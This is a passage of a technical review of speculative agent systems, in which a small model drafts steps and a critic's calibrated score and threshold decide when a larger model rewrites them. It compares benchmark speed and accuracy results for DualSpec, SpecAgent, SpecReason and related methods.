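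The weighted average does better than an ordinary judge partly because it breaks ties. In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. In one attempt, the agent checked its new query properly, and in the other, it checked the query only against a modified copy of the database. In 100 evaluations on a five-point scale, an ordinary judge scored the right attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. The weighted average over the same five points was higher for the right attempt 69 times and for the wrong one 31 times. With 20 levels, the split was 77 to 23.

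Flipping a coin to break the judge's 88 ties would have produced about 56 correct choices, so the probabilities contained useful information that the judge's single number left out. But using the probabilities also produced 23 wrong choices, while the judge had made none. A critic that must accept or reject could use the fallback when scores tie, and for that purpose the ordinary judge's tendency to tie rather than choose wrongly might be preferable.

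Kwok and colleagues used a tournament to choose among finished attempts. It first compares each attempt with two others, placing it first in one prompt and second in the other to offset any preference for either position. It then compares the leaders with all the other attempts. When GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, a single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time and the tournament winner 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, choosing among three models' attempts raised the success rate from 76.1% to 78.2%, while a perfect judge would have reached 84.4%. On medical record tasks, the rate rose from 70.2% to 73.3%.

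In the Terminal-Bench test, the critic was weaker than the model whose work it judged. It could still help because it compared several complete attempts and had time to reason about them.

In another experiment, which is closer to checking an agent's next step, the system sampled several actions at each step and kept the highest-scoring one. Sampling nine actions instead of one raised success from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, which tests agents that use tools, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench with a weaker agent. These gains come from choosing among alternatives, whereas DualSpec's critic must decide whether a single draft is good enough.

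Kwok and colleagues also compared their score with P(True) on videos of robots. They measured whether the score rose as a robot got further through its task, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if each moment scores higher than the one before. Their method reached 0.966. A method based on P(True) reached only 0.565, because its score tended to jump almost immediately to 1.0 and stay there. Converting that probability to a margin would spread out the values near 1, but it would barely change the rank correlation because their order would stay almost the same.

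### When an interface returns no log-probabilities

All of these scores require access to the model's token probabilities. Developers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can read every logit, as Zhong and colleagues did with both of their critics. Customers of a commercial model get only what its interface returns. Kwok and colleagues reported in July 2026 that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned up to 20 log-probabilities for each token, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 returned none. Access can also differ between models from the same company, since OpenAI's interface does return log-probabilities for GPT-4o, an earlier model.

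A developer who can't get log-probabilities can ask the critic for its verdict many times and count the answers. At a temperature of 1, the fraction of Yes-or-No answers that are Yes estimates the two-way share. If the critic reasons before each answer, the fraction estimates the average that Zhang and colleagues compute from their 32 checks.

Counting is imprecise unless there are many samples. If the true share is 0.90, 20 samples will usually contain between 16 and 20 acceptances. Sixteen acceptances would give an estimated margin of 1.39, and twenty would give an infinite one. Telling a share of 0.99 from one of 0.999 takes hundreds of samples. The calls can run at the same time, but each one costs money, and the scheme is meant to use the large model less.

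Asking the critic to write a confidence level or score takes less compute. The critic generates this number as text, and it need not match the probability the critic would assign to "Yes". Models also tend to repeat a few values. If many drafts receive an 8 out of 10, moving the threshold from 8 to 9 sends all of them to the fallback.

Kwok and colleagues compared two ways to pick the successful attempt from a pair. In one, GPT-5.5 writes scores from 1 to 10. In the other, GPT-5.5 writes an analysis of both attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reads it and provides the log-probabilities. With one evaluation per pair, the written scores picked the successful attempt 74.9% of the time and tied 10.9% of the time. The two-model method picked it 80.1% of the time and never tied.

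That gain is smaller than it looks, because this test counts a tie as a failure. Breaking GPT-5.5's ties at random would raise its accuracy to just over 80%, about the same as the combination. With 16 evaluations, random tie-breaking would give 81.6%, against 81.2% for the combination. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone is the more useful comparison, and it scored 74.7% with one evaluation. GPT-5.5's analysis added more than five percentage points to that, but takes too long to write for a quick check of each step.

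## Setting the threshold for acceptance

### How DualSpec chooses τ

The scale of the verification score depends on the critic, so a threshold that suits one model can be far too strict or too lenient for another. Zhong and colleagues therefore choose the threshold, τ, by running the agent on held-out GAIA questions at a range of values and looking for the one that accepts the most drafts while preserving the accuracy of the final answers. They aim for an intervention rate (the share of steps the large model rewrites) of about 20%. They then keep τ fixed, including on two other benchmarks for research agents, XBench-DeepSearch and Seal-0.

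The 20% target comes from a test that varied only τ. Accuracy rose as the large model intervened more often, then levelled off. At an intervention rate of 20 to 30%, the agent did about as well as one that used the large model for every step. This plateau makes sense if the critic ranks drafts well, because the first rejections remove the worst drafts and later ones mostly replace drafts that were already good enough.

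Zhong and colleagues also had the large models score every draft step in complete runs. Runs that ended in a correct answer had higher average scores than runs that ended in a wrong one, and higher 25th-percentile scores, which reflect a run's more doubtful steps. The scores therefore carry some information about the run as a whole. They don't establish how likely a step with a given score is to be good, since a correct run can include bad steps and a failed run many good ones.

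Setting an intervention rate determines how often the large model steps in, but not how many bad drafts it accepts. Suppose it rejects 20 of every 100 drafts. The table shows how many bad drafts it would accept if it rejected the worst drafts first and if it rejected drafts at random.

| Bad drafts in 100 | Accepted by a perfect critic | Accepted by a random critic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 20 | 0 | 16 |
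| 30 | 10 | 24 |

Final-answer accuracy gives some protection against a poor critic, but it is a coarse measure. The held-out questions are only part of GAIA's 103, so each one changes accuracy by about one percentage point or more, and several neighbouring thresholds can easily look equally good.

### A threshold from costs

A developer can also work out the threshold from what mistakes and delays cost. Let p be the chance that the draft is good, q the chance that the large model's own step would be good, L the loss from a bad step and F the cost of the fallback. L and F need the same unit, such as minutes of delay. Accepting the draft has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. The fallback has an expected cost of F + (1 − q)L, because the large model can also get the step wrong. Accepting is at least as cheap when

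p ≥ q − F/L

With q at 0.97, F at 1 and L at 20, the threshold is 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92. If the score is calibrated, this corresponds to a margin of ln(0.92/0.08), or about 2.44. The next table changes only the loss, L.

| Loss from a bad step (L) | Lowest acceptable p | Calibrated margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 2.44 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 3.18 |

When the loss from a bad step is only twice the cost of the fallback, the system should accept some drafts that are more likely bad than good. The threshold never rises above q, the fallback's reliability, however large the loss, because the system has no reason to reject a draft that is at least as reliable as its replacement. The rule leaves out the cost of the draft and the check because the system has already paid for both when it decides.

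The loss L varies between steps. A poor search may waste one turn, while a wrong final answer ruins the whole run, so the rule sets a higher τ for final answers than for searches. L also has to include any later mistakes that a bad step causes, which makes it hard to estimate.

The chance that the large model's own step is good also varies, and is probably lowest on the steps the critic rejects. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, measured a similar effect in the scoring of students' mathematical explanations. A small model scored each explanation and stated its confidence, and a large model took over when the confidence was low. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with human scorers was 0.82 across all 2,100 decisions, but only 0.47 on the 139 that Claude Haiku 4.5 was least sure of. That was still much better than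 Haiku's 0.21.

A fixed τ does not reflect this variation. Suppose that on a hard step p is 0.58 and q is 0.60. With F at 1 and L at 20, the threshold for this step is 0.55, so the system should accept the draft. With a threshold based on the average q of 0.97, the system would reject the draft and spend 1 on a fallback that reduces the expected loss by only 0.4.

### Ranking, calibration and refitting

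The cost rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 92% of drafts with a p of 0.92 turn out well. A critic can rank drafts perfectly even if its p is not calibrated.

Suppose a critic is biased towards Yes and adds 2 to every margin. A draft with a 61% chance of being good should have a margin of 0.44, but it gets 2.44 and just passes a threshold meant to require a 92% chance. The bias doesn't change the order of the drafts, so raising τ by 2, to 4.44, would correct every decision. Choosing τ through trial runs, as Zhong and colleagues do, can make this correction without anyone measuring the bias, but a developer who takes τ from the cost rule has to measure it.

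A useful score has to be both calibrated and sharp, meaning that it is often close to 0 or 1. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a verifier that assigns every answer the average chance of being correct. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but they can't distinguish one answer from another.

To calibrate a score, a developer collects drafts, labels each one good or bad, and fits a formula that turns margins into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every margin m by one number T:

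p = 1/(1 + e^(−m/T))

Platt scaling fits a multiplier a and a shift b:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(a·m + b)))

According to *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), the developer picks the parameter values that make the observed labels most probable, using data kept out of both training and testing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b set to 0. Temperature scaling can shrink scores that are too extreme, but it can't remove a constant bias toward one answer, because a margin of 0 always stays at 50%.

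With a Platt fit, the threshold for a required probability c is

τ = (ln(c/(1 − c)) − b)/a

If a is 0.4 and b is −0.8, an acceptance threshold of 0.92 requires a raw margin of about 8.1. At that margin, Yes receives 99.97% of the probability the critic assigns to Yes and No combined.

Neither method changes how the drafts rank as long as the multiplier is positive. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a positive multiplier for all 22 combinations of model and task in its tests. Refitting therefore gives the scores a meaning but doesn't make the critic better at telling good drafts from bad ones.

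*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested temperature scaling on a score with the same formula as DualSpec's margin. Six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters decided whether to flag texts as harmful, and the score compared the log-probabilities of the two permitted answers. All six were overconfident. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. At a temperature of 9.0, a margin of 9 becomes 1, so a probability of 99.99% falls to 73%.

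One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85% of the harmless texts and missed only 8% of the harmful ones. Temperature scaling left both figures unchanged, so correcting this bias toward flagging requires shifting the scores or changing the threshold. The bias can also come partly from the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for the two answers, the more common type of error reversed in 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The shift or threshold therefore has to be refitted when the critic's prompt changes.

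Some scores contain too little information for a refit to help. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that models put nearly all the probability on one token in its scientific question-answering tests. It argues that differences between such large margins are mostly noise, which no temperature can fix. Hu's results show that this doesn't happen with every judge, so developers have to check their own critic's margins.

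Platt scaling has also worked on a score that didn't come from token probabilities. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) scored each answer by the share of its checkable claims that passed a check. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of this score from 0.111 to 0.060 on 484 held-out answers.

Labels are harder to get for an agent than for answers like these. Someone has to judge whether each search was a good next step, or continue the run from both the draft and the large model's alternative and compare the results. Searches and visits may also need separate fits, because DualSpec usually takes them from different drafters. That would halve the number of labels for each fit and make overfitting more likely.

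### How well calibrated judges are

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort judgements into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of judgements that were right. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of judgements in its bin. An error of 0.10 means confidence is off by ten percentage points on average.

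*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured this for judges that predicted which of two texts people preferred. The table shows some of its results next to Hu's and Burleigh's. None of these tests concerned agents' actions, and Burleigh's models rated their confidence in their own decisions.

| Source | Judge | Task | Error of token probabilities | Error of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
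| Jung and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Chatbot answers | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Jung and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Summaries | 0.196 | 0.194 |
| Hu | Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful texts | 0.126 | 0.088 |
| Hu | Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful texts | 0.368 | 0.189 |
| Burleigh | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Students' explanations | Not measured | 0.042 |
| Burleigh | GPT-5.4 nano | Students' explanations | Not measured | 0.073 |
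| Burleigh | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Students' explanations | Not measured | 0.097 |

Two of the three newer models in Burleigh's test had lower errors than any of the older models in the table, but the tasks also differed. Even when the average error is low, the error near the threshold can be large, and that is where it matters most. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge compared 490 pairs of answers. When its token probabilities gave the first answer at least an 80% chance of being better, the average probability was 98%, but the first answer was better only 61% of the time. When the judge stated a probability of at least 80%, the average was 88% and the first answer was better 76% of the time.

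Stated confidence was also better calibrated for all six of Hu's models, but token probabilities ranked decisions better, meaning that wrong decisions more often had low scores. Jung and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 Turbo's token probabilities ranked its judgements better. These results favour token probabilities when labels are available, because refitting can correct calibration but not ranking. On the 490 pairs, however, the stated probabilities were better at ranking as well as calibration, and the token probabilities had little relation to which answer won except at the top of the scale.

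Calibration on one task may not carry over to another. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight models on picking the better of two answers. Much like DualSpec's critic, these models return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. On everyday chatbot requests, Solar Decide was 90% sure on average but right only 67% of the time, and its calibration error was 0.25. On mathematics and science questions, its error was 0.03. Another model, Kev 4B, had a lower error on everyday requests (0.10) than on mathematics and science (0.20).

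Better-calibrated models weren't less biased. Perplexity Decider had a calibration error of only 0.07 on the everyday requests, but when the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, it changed 26 more verdicts out of 100 than would have changed by chance.

Differences in how models use the confidence scale directly affect cost. For each pair of models, Burleigh chose the cheapest threshold that kept agreement with human scorers within 0.02 of the large model's. For the two Claude models, a threshold of 0.77 stated confidence sent 7% of decisions to the large model. For the two GPT models, a similar threshold of 0.80 sent 47%, because GPT-5.4 nano understated its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave only three different confidence values in 2,100 decisions, and no threshold met the target.

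### When the share of good drafts changes

A threshold can become wrong even if the critic hasn't changed, because the share of good drafts can change. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a draft is good are the log-odds before the check, which depend on that share, plus the evidence from the critic's score, which depends on how much more often good drafts get that score than bad ones.

If 90% of drafts are good, the log-odds before the check are ln 9, or 2.20. If the agent moves to harder questions and only 60% are good, they are ln 1.5, or 0.41, so every draft's log-odds fall by about 1.79. A draft that was exactly at the bar of 0.92 now has only a 66% chance of being good. To keep the same bar, the developer has to raise τ by 1.79 on the calibrated scale, or about 4.5 in the raw margin with the multiplier of 0.4 from the earlier example.

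The next table shows the result counts for 100 drafts at the same τ, given a critic that accepts 90% of good drafts and rejects 60% of bad ones.

| | 90% of drafts good | 60% of drafts good |
|---|---|---|
| Good drafts accepted | 81 | 54 |
| Bad drafts accepted | 4 | 16 |
| Intervention rate | 15% | 30% |
| Share of accepted drafts that are bad | 4.7% | 22.9% |

The large model steps in twice as often, but four times as many bad drafts still pass. If the developer lowered τ to bring the intervention rate back to 15%, even more bad drafts would pass. Keeping the intervention rate fixed therefore moves the threshold in the wrong direction when drafts get worse.

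The large model also does worse on harder questions, which partly offsets the change. If q falls from 0.97 to 0.80, the cost rule lowers the threshold from 0.92 to 0.75, which corresponds to a margin of 1.10. Adding the shift of 1.79 gives 2.89 on the old scale, up from 2.44. The calculation also assumes that good drafts and bad drafts each get the same range of scores on both tasks. This assumption would fail if the new questions confused the critic, and measuring the effect would require new labels.

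Zhong and colleagues' two benchmarks are a mild test of a fixed τ because they were about equally hard for each model. Working alone, the larger MiroThinker model answered 63.1% of the GAIA questions and 66% of the XBench questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B answered 29.1% and 27%. A threshold that works on both benchmarks could still fail on a task where the share of good drafts is very different.

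### Allowing for chance in the sweep

A threshold can also look better than it is because of luck in the sample. Suppose a developer wants at most 10% of accepted drafts to be bad, and finds a τ at which 16 of 200 accepted drafts are bad. The observed rate is 8%, but a true rate of about 11% would still produce 16 or fewer bad drafts one time in ten.

Jung and colleagues aim to keep the error rate within a target in a system for comparing two answers. A cheap judge goes first, a stronger one takes over if its confidence is below a threshold, and the system gives no verdict if the strongest judge is also unsure. To set a threshold, they start with a very strict one and lower it in small steps, using 500 labelled examples. At each step, they calculate the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the errors they see, and they stop before it exceeds the target.

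They repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data and counted how often agreement with people reached the target on the remaining examples.

| Way to set the threshold | Summaries, 90% target | Chatbot answers, 85% target |
|---|---|---|
| Take GPT-4 Turbo's confidence at face value | 42.0% | 0.1% |
| Use the lowest threshold that meets the target in the sample | 47.5% | 54.4% |
| Use the upper limit, with a series of judges | 90.8% | 91.0% |

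The plain sweep missed the target about half the time. The stricter method missed it about 9% of the time, within the 10% chance of failure that Jung and colleagues had allowed, but it gave a verdict on only 56% of the summary pairs and 63% of the chatbot pairs.

For a critic of drafts, the equivalent guarantee would be that at least a certain share of accepted drafts are good. It would hold only if the labelled drafts and the new ones were independent samples from the same source. Jung and colleagues relaxed this assumption by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others, and the method still met its target more than 90% of the time. An agent's drafts also break the assumption because the steps of one run share a question and a history, so 500 drafts from 25 runs contain less information than 500 drafts from separate runs. Changing τ also changes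 which steps the agent takes later. A developer could label one random step from each run, or treat the whole run as a single example.

### Testing a whole run

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. After every action, a verifier scores the run so far, and the method uses these scores to flag runs that are likely to fail. Checking repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If each of ten independent checks has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a successful run, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

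Their method combines all the scores so far into one ratio, which measures how much more likely those scores are in a failed run than in a successful one. They estimate this ratio with a simple statistical model for each step. Suppose 60% of runs succeed, so the odds of failure start at 2 to 3. If the scores from the first four steps lower the estimated chance of success to 20%, the odds of failure rise to 4 to 1. The ratio is 6 because the odds are now six times as high.

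If the ratio were exact, flagging a run when the ratio reached 1/α would keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, however many steps the run took. A limit of 10% would mean flagging at 10, so the run in the example would continue. Because the ratio is only an estimate, Sadhuka and colleagues instead record its highest value in each of a set of successful labelled runs, and set the cut-off so that few of those runs would have crossed it. With their settings for a 10% limit, this method needs at least 49 successful runs. In practice, a few hundred labelled runs worked well.

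On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several sources, they allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%.

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Raw score with a cut-off set on successful runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Recalibrating the verifier didn't keep false alarms within the limit. A calibrated score gives the chance that a run with that score will succeed, whereas the false-alarm rate is the chance that a successful run will get a low score at some point.

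The guarantee covers only successful runs. It doesn't limit unnoticed failures, although the developer can use the same method to limit those instead by swapping the two groups. It also requires the labelled runs to come from the same source as the new ones, so it no longer applies if the task changes. The savings can also be modest. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping flagged runs cut token use by 16% but reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%.

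### Adding a costlier check

DualSpec has one threshold because it can only accept the draft or replace it. Kiyani and colleagues add a third option, a more reliable check that uses more resources. Suppose the penalty is 1 for using this check, 10 for a false acceptance and 4 for a false rejection. If the initial score p is a calibrated probability that the draft is correct, the expected penalty is 10(1 − p) for accepting and 4p for rejecting. Accepting has the lowest expected penalty when p is above 0.90, rejecting does when p is below 0.25, and the extra check does in between. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy needs at most two thresholds when the score is calibrated.

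They also give a method that needs no calibration and sets its thresholds as it runs. The developer chooses the largest share of bad drafts that may pass, say 5%, and a similar limit for good drafts that are rejected. Whenever the costly check finds a bad draft, the acceptance threshold goes up if the draft scored high enough to be accepted, and down by a much smaller amount if it didn't. The increases and decreases balance when 5% of bad drafts score above the threshold.

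The method has to audit some drafts at random, even when the low-compute score is very high or very low. Otherwise, it could accept a long series of bad drafts without detecting the errors. Because it audits only a fraction of these drafts, each audit moves the threshold further to compensate for the skipped ones.

The guarantee holds for drafts from any source, even when later drafts depend on earlier decisions, as they do in an agent. But it is loose unless there is a lot of data. With audits of 10% of drafts, a typical step size and a 10% chance of failure, it allows the false-acceptance rate to exceed its target by 32 percentage points after 1,000 bad drafts, and by about 3 points after 100,000. Error rates in the experiments were much closer to their targets, with final rates between 4.3% and 5.3% for a 5% target on mathematics problems.

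One experiment resembles checking an agent's next action. GPT-4o-mini solved small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time, and DeepSeek-Chat wrote down a probability that each move was correct. A program that knew the solution served as the resource-intensive check.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Costly checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap score only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Two thresholds, 20% error limits | 36.2% | 0.76 |
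| Two thresholds, 5% error limits | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Two thresholds, 1% error limits | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Costly check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |

The two thresholds kept most of the benefit with about half the checks. The reduction in checks was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the low-compute scores were less decisive. The system solved 60% of these problems with 2 compute-intensive checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8.

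No program can check whether a web-research agent has chosen the right next search, so the slower check might be a person or the large model with time to reason. The guarantee assumes that this check's verdicts are correct. If the large model still makes the same mistake after reasoning, the method counts the bad draft as good.

The error limits are also averages over all the drafts. If five-sixths of the bad drafts are searches and the rest are final answers, an overall false-acceptance rate of 5% could mean 1% for searches and 25% for final answers. A developer could set a separate threshold for each, but each threshold would be based on fewer bad drafts and would take longer to settle.

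## What the measured systems gain and lose

The threshold determines how often the large model intervenes, and this intervention rate largely determines how much time the system saves. Every step needs a draft and a check, but only a rejected draft also needs the large model's full reasoning.

### The time per step

Let D be the time to draft a step, C the time to check it, F the time the large model takes to write a step with full reasoning, and r the intervention rate. The average time per step is

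D + C + rF

If F is 1, D is 0.25, C is 0.05 and r is 0.2, a step takes 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.5 on average. The system is then twice as fast as the large model alone. Only the intervention rate changes in the table.

| Intervention rate | Time per step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 3.3× |
| 20% | 0.50 | 2.0× |
| 40% | 0.70 | 1.4× |
| 70% | 1.00 | None |
| 90% | 1.20 | 0.8× (slower) |

*Vanguard* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, the system saves time only if D + C is less than (1 − r)F. With the figures above, the critic can reject up to 70% of drafts before the system becomes slower than the large model alone. At an intervention rate of 20%, the system could be at most five times as fast as the large model, even if drafts and checks were instant.

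The formula assumes that the run has the same number of steps either way. If accepted bad searches stretch a run from 10 steps to 12, a speed-up of 2 falls to 1.67. The formula also leaves out time spent waiting for tools. If waiting for web pages adds 0.3 to each step, the times per step become 1.3 and 0.8, and the speed-up falls to 1.6.

A system can also answer sooner while doing more computation. The large model has to read every draft, including the ones it accepts, and in DualSpec it also writes its own draft while the small model reasons.

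### DualSpec's speed and accuracy

Zhong and colleagues tested DualSpec with three pairs of models on three benchmarks for research agents, GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch and Seal-0. It was 1.33 to 3.28 times as fast as the large model alone, and about twice as fast on average, with similar accuracy. It also balanced speed and accuracy better than two earlier systems that compare the draft with the large model's own action.

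| Large model | Small model | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker, 72 billion parameters | MiroThinker, 8 billion | 1.8× |
| MiroThinker, 72 billion parameters | MiroThinker, 30 billion | 2.6× |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion | 1.5× |

The 30-billion-parameter drafter gave the largest gain because it is fast for a model of its ability, using only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, and because its better drafts need fewer interventions.

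These results fit the running-time formula reasonably well. If the large model rewrites 20% of steps and the number of steps stays the same, a speed-up of 2 means that drafting and checking together take 0.3 of the time the large model takes to write a step. The best speed-up, 3.28, would leave only about 0.10 for both, so in that case the large model may have rewritten a smaller share of steps, or the runs may have been shorter.

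### How much the critic contributed

The headline result combines the critic's contribution with the drafters'. An ablation by Zhong and colleagues gives a better idea of each, because it kept the check and changed only the drafters. The table shows final-answer accuracy, with speed-ups calculated from their timings.

| Models and benchmark | Large model alone | Small-model drafts | Large-model drafts without reasoning | DualSpec's mixed drafts |
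|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker 72B and 8B, GAIA | 63.1% | 56.3% (1.6×) | 59.2% (1.8×) | 63.1% (1.7×) |
| MiroThinker 72B and 8B, XBench | 66% | 65% (2.0×) | 65% (2.0×) | 66% (2.1×) |
| Qwen3 32B and 4B, GAIA | 29.1% | 25.2% (2.5×) | 27.1% (1.2×) | 30.1% (1.7×) |
| Qwen3 32B and 4B, XBench | 27% | 26% (1.4×) | 25% (1.5×) | 27% (1.7×) |

In the first row, the large model answered 65 of the 103 GAIA questions correctly. The system with small-model drafts answered 58, even though the critic checked those drafts and could send any of them to the fallback.

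The score was also 56.3% in the earlier test that replaced one type of draft at a time, when the small model wrote only the visits. The description of that test mentions no critic. Having the small model write the searches did not lower the score there, so the loss seems to come from its choice of pages, and the critic seems to have accepted those choices. DualSpec's prompt may be part of the reason, since it gives no clear basis for rejecting a poor choice of new page.

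With only 103 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of almost five percentage points. Whether chance could explain a gap of seven questions depends on how many questions each system alone solved. If the large model alone solved seven and the other system alone solved none, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. If the counts were 12 and 5, it would happen about 14% of the time. Small-model drafts scored lower in all four rows, which makes a real loss more likely, but in two of them the difference was one point.

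The same uncertainty applies to the favorable results. DualSpec's mixed drafts matched the large model's 63.1% exactly, but on a test of 103 questions, a system that is a few points worse could get the same score by chance.

Neither half of DualSpec's draft mix lowered accuracy when Zhong and colleagues tried it on its own, so the mixed drafts were good before any check. DualSpec may therefore keep its accuracy mainly by giving each type of action to a suitable drafter. The fallback also seems to help, because accuracy rose with the intervention rate before levelling off. But having a large model reason in full on a fifth of the steps might help even if those steps were picked at random. Measuring what the critic's judgement adds would require comparing it with random rejection at the same rate.

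### Other agents with a critic

*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic on agents that can change records as well as read them. In the SpecAgent system, a 4-billion-parameter model drafts a segment of several steps. It runs searches and lookups immediately but holds the first action that would change something, such as a refund. A 397-billion-parameter model then reads the whole segment, keeps the steps before the first bad one, and usually writes a replacement for that step along with its reason. It gives its verdict in words, not as a margin. A segment that reaches the maximum length (six steps in the customer-service tests) and contains only lookups goes through without review.

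| Customer-service tasks | Small model alone | Large model alone | SpecAgent | SpecAgent's time, compared with the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 41% |
| Retail | 80.4% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 54% |

The small model was already close to the large one on these tasks, and the airline set has only 50 of them, so the gap to recover was about three tasks. Two harder benchmarks are more informative. On 600 business workflows, the small model completed 6.8% and the large model 15.2%, and SpecAgent recovered 44% of the difference. On food-delivery tasks, it recovered 75% of the difference. The system was faster on both, but it did an estimated 30 to 38% more arithmetic on the customer-service and business tasks and 87% more on the delivery tasks.

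Reviewing several steps at once requires fewer verdicts, but a rejection also discards every later step in the segment. Wang and colleagues give a formula for this waste. With segments of six steps and a 90% chance of accepting each step, the small model drafts about 1.3 steps for every step the system keeps. At 60%, it drafts 2.5. If a small-model step takes a quarter as long as a large-model step, drafting at the 60% rate takes 0.63 of the time of a large-model step for every step kept.

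Mao and colleagues used a critic to improve on the large model's accuracy. Their agents choose actions from a screenshot or camera image. A model with 2 billion parameters writes four candidate steps, and a separate decision model estimates the probability that each is right. The system takes the best candidate if its probability reaches a threshold. Otherwise, a model with 8 billion parameters writes the step. The system was significantly more accurate than the larger model alone on websites and household tasks, and at least as accurate on phones.

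The gain is possible because at least one of the small model's four attempts at a step was correct about as often as the large model was, and the two models did not always succeed on the same steps. Most of these tests gave the agent a correct history at every step, so errors could not build up. But Mao and colleagues also ran complete episodes in a simple grid world, where the advantage over the large model was much greater.

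The critic in these tests was the decision model, not the large model. When Mao and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter model the same question about each candidate, its judgments were less accurate than the decision model's. They also found that when a large model checks drafts, the probabilities it assigns are almost all near zero or one, so adjusting the threshold changes few decisions.

Some of the gain from generating several candidates can come from sampling alone. In tests by Purohit and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 83.0% of a set of mathematics problems in one attempt and 84.9% by majority vote over several. Their system reached 85.4% by sampling several versions of each step and checking the most typical one with the models' internal signals rather than a critic's verdict. Comparing that system with a single attempt by the large model would therefore overstate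 what the check adds.

### SpecReason and its retests

Researchers have also measured critics on written reasoning, which involves no actions. Pan and colleagues reported that SpecReason, which uses ratings from 0 to 9, was 1.4 to 3.0 times as fast as the large model alone and 0.4 to 9.0 percentage points more accurate. They tested two large models with 32 billion parameters each and two small ones with 1.5 billion each on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The small model wrote between 37% and 80% of the steps.

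SpecReason can be more accurate than the large model alone, even though a weaker model does much of the work. Pan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small models' shorter writing, which let SpecReason reach an answer more often within the limit of 8,192 tokens. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, one pair of models beat the large model by 16.2 points with a limit of 4,096 tokens and by 4.7 points with 8,192. Pan and colleagues also attribute some of the gain to the explicit check at every step.

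Two groups with rival systems later retested the method. Liu and He allowed at least 32,000 tokens, so the large model had room to finish. Their figures are averages over five sets of problems in mathematics, science and code. *SSR* used one of Pan and colleagues' model pairs and their limit of 8,192 tokens.

| Test | Large model alone | Ratings of 7 or more accepted | Only ratings of 9 accepted |
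|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and He, DeepSeek models | 82.0% | 64.8% (1.72×) | 76.5% (0.96×) |
| Liu and He, Qwen3 models | 86.3% | 68.0% (1.36×) | 80.5% (1.09×) |
| *SSR*, MATH-500 | 87.3% | 76.0% (3.6×) | 78.0% (1.6×) |
| *SSR*, AIME | 38.9% | 32.2% (1.5×) | 47.8% (0.8×) |
| *SSR*, LiveMathBench | 63.7% | 60.9% (2.1×) | 70.3% (1.0×) |

With a cut-off of 7, accuracy fell in every row. With a cut-off of 9, it still fell in three rows, and the two rows where it rose showed no saving in time.

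The larger token limit explains why the accuracy gain disappeared in Liu and He's tests, but not why accuracy fell 17 points below the large model's. The choice of critic may explain part of that drop. When Pan and colleagues switched to a different large model with 70 billion parameters, they judged it to be worse at assessing steps and raised the cut-off to protect accuracy. The small model's share of the steps then fell from 40.8% to 23.2%, and the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.5 times. Liu and He used the same two cut-offs for both of their model pairs, and they had less reason to tune a competing method than their own.

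This can't be the whole explanation, because *SSR* used a critic that Pan and colleagues had chosen and still found a loss of 11 points on MATH-500. Hu and colleagues, who also propose a rival method, reported that SpecReason accepted few drafts and lost accuracy on problems with images. These retests all come from competitors, so the exact size of the losses is doubtful. But they all indicate that a rating of 7 from a large model does not reliably protect accuracy.

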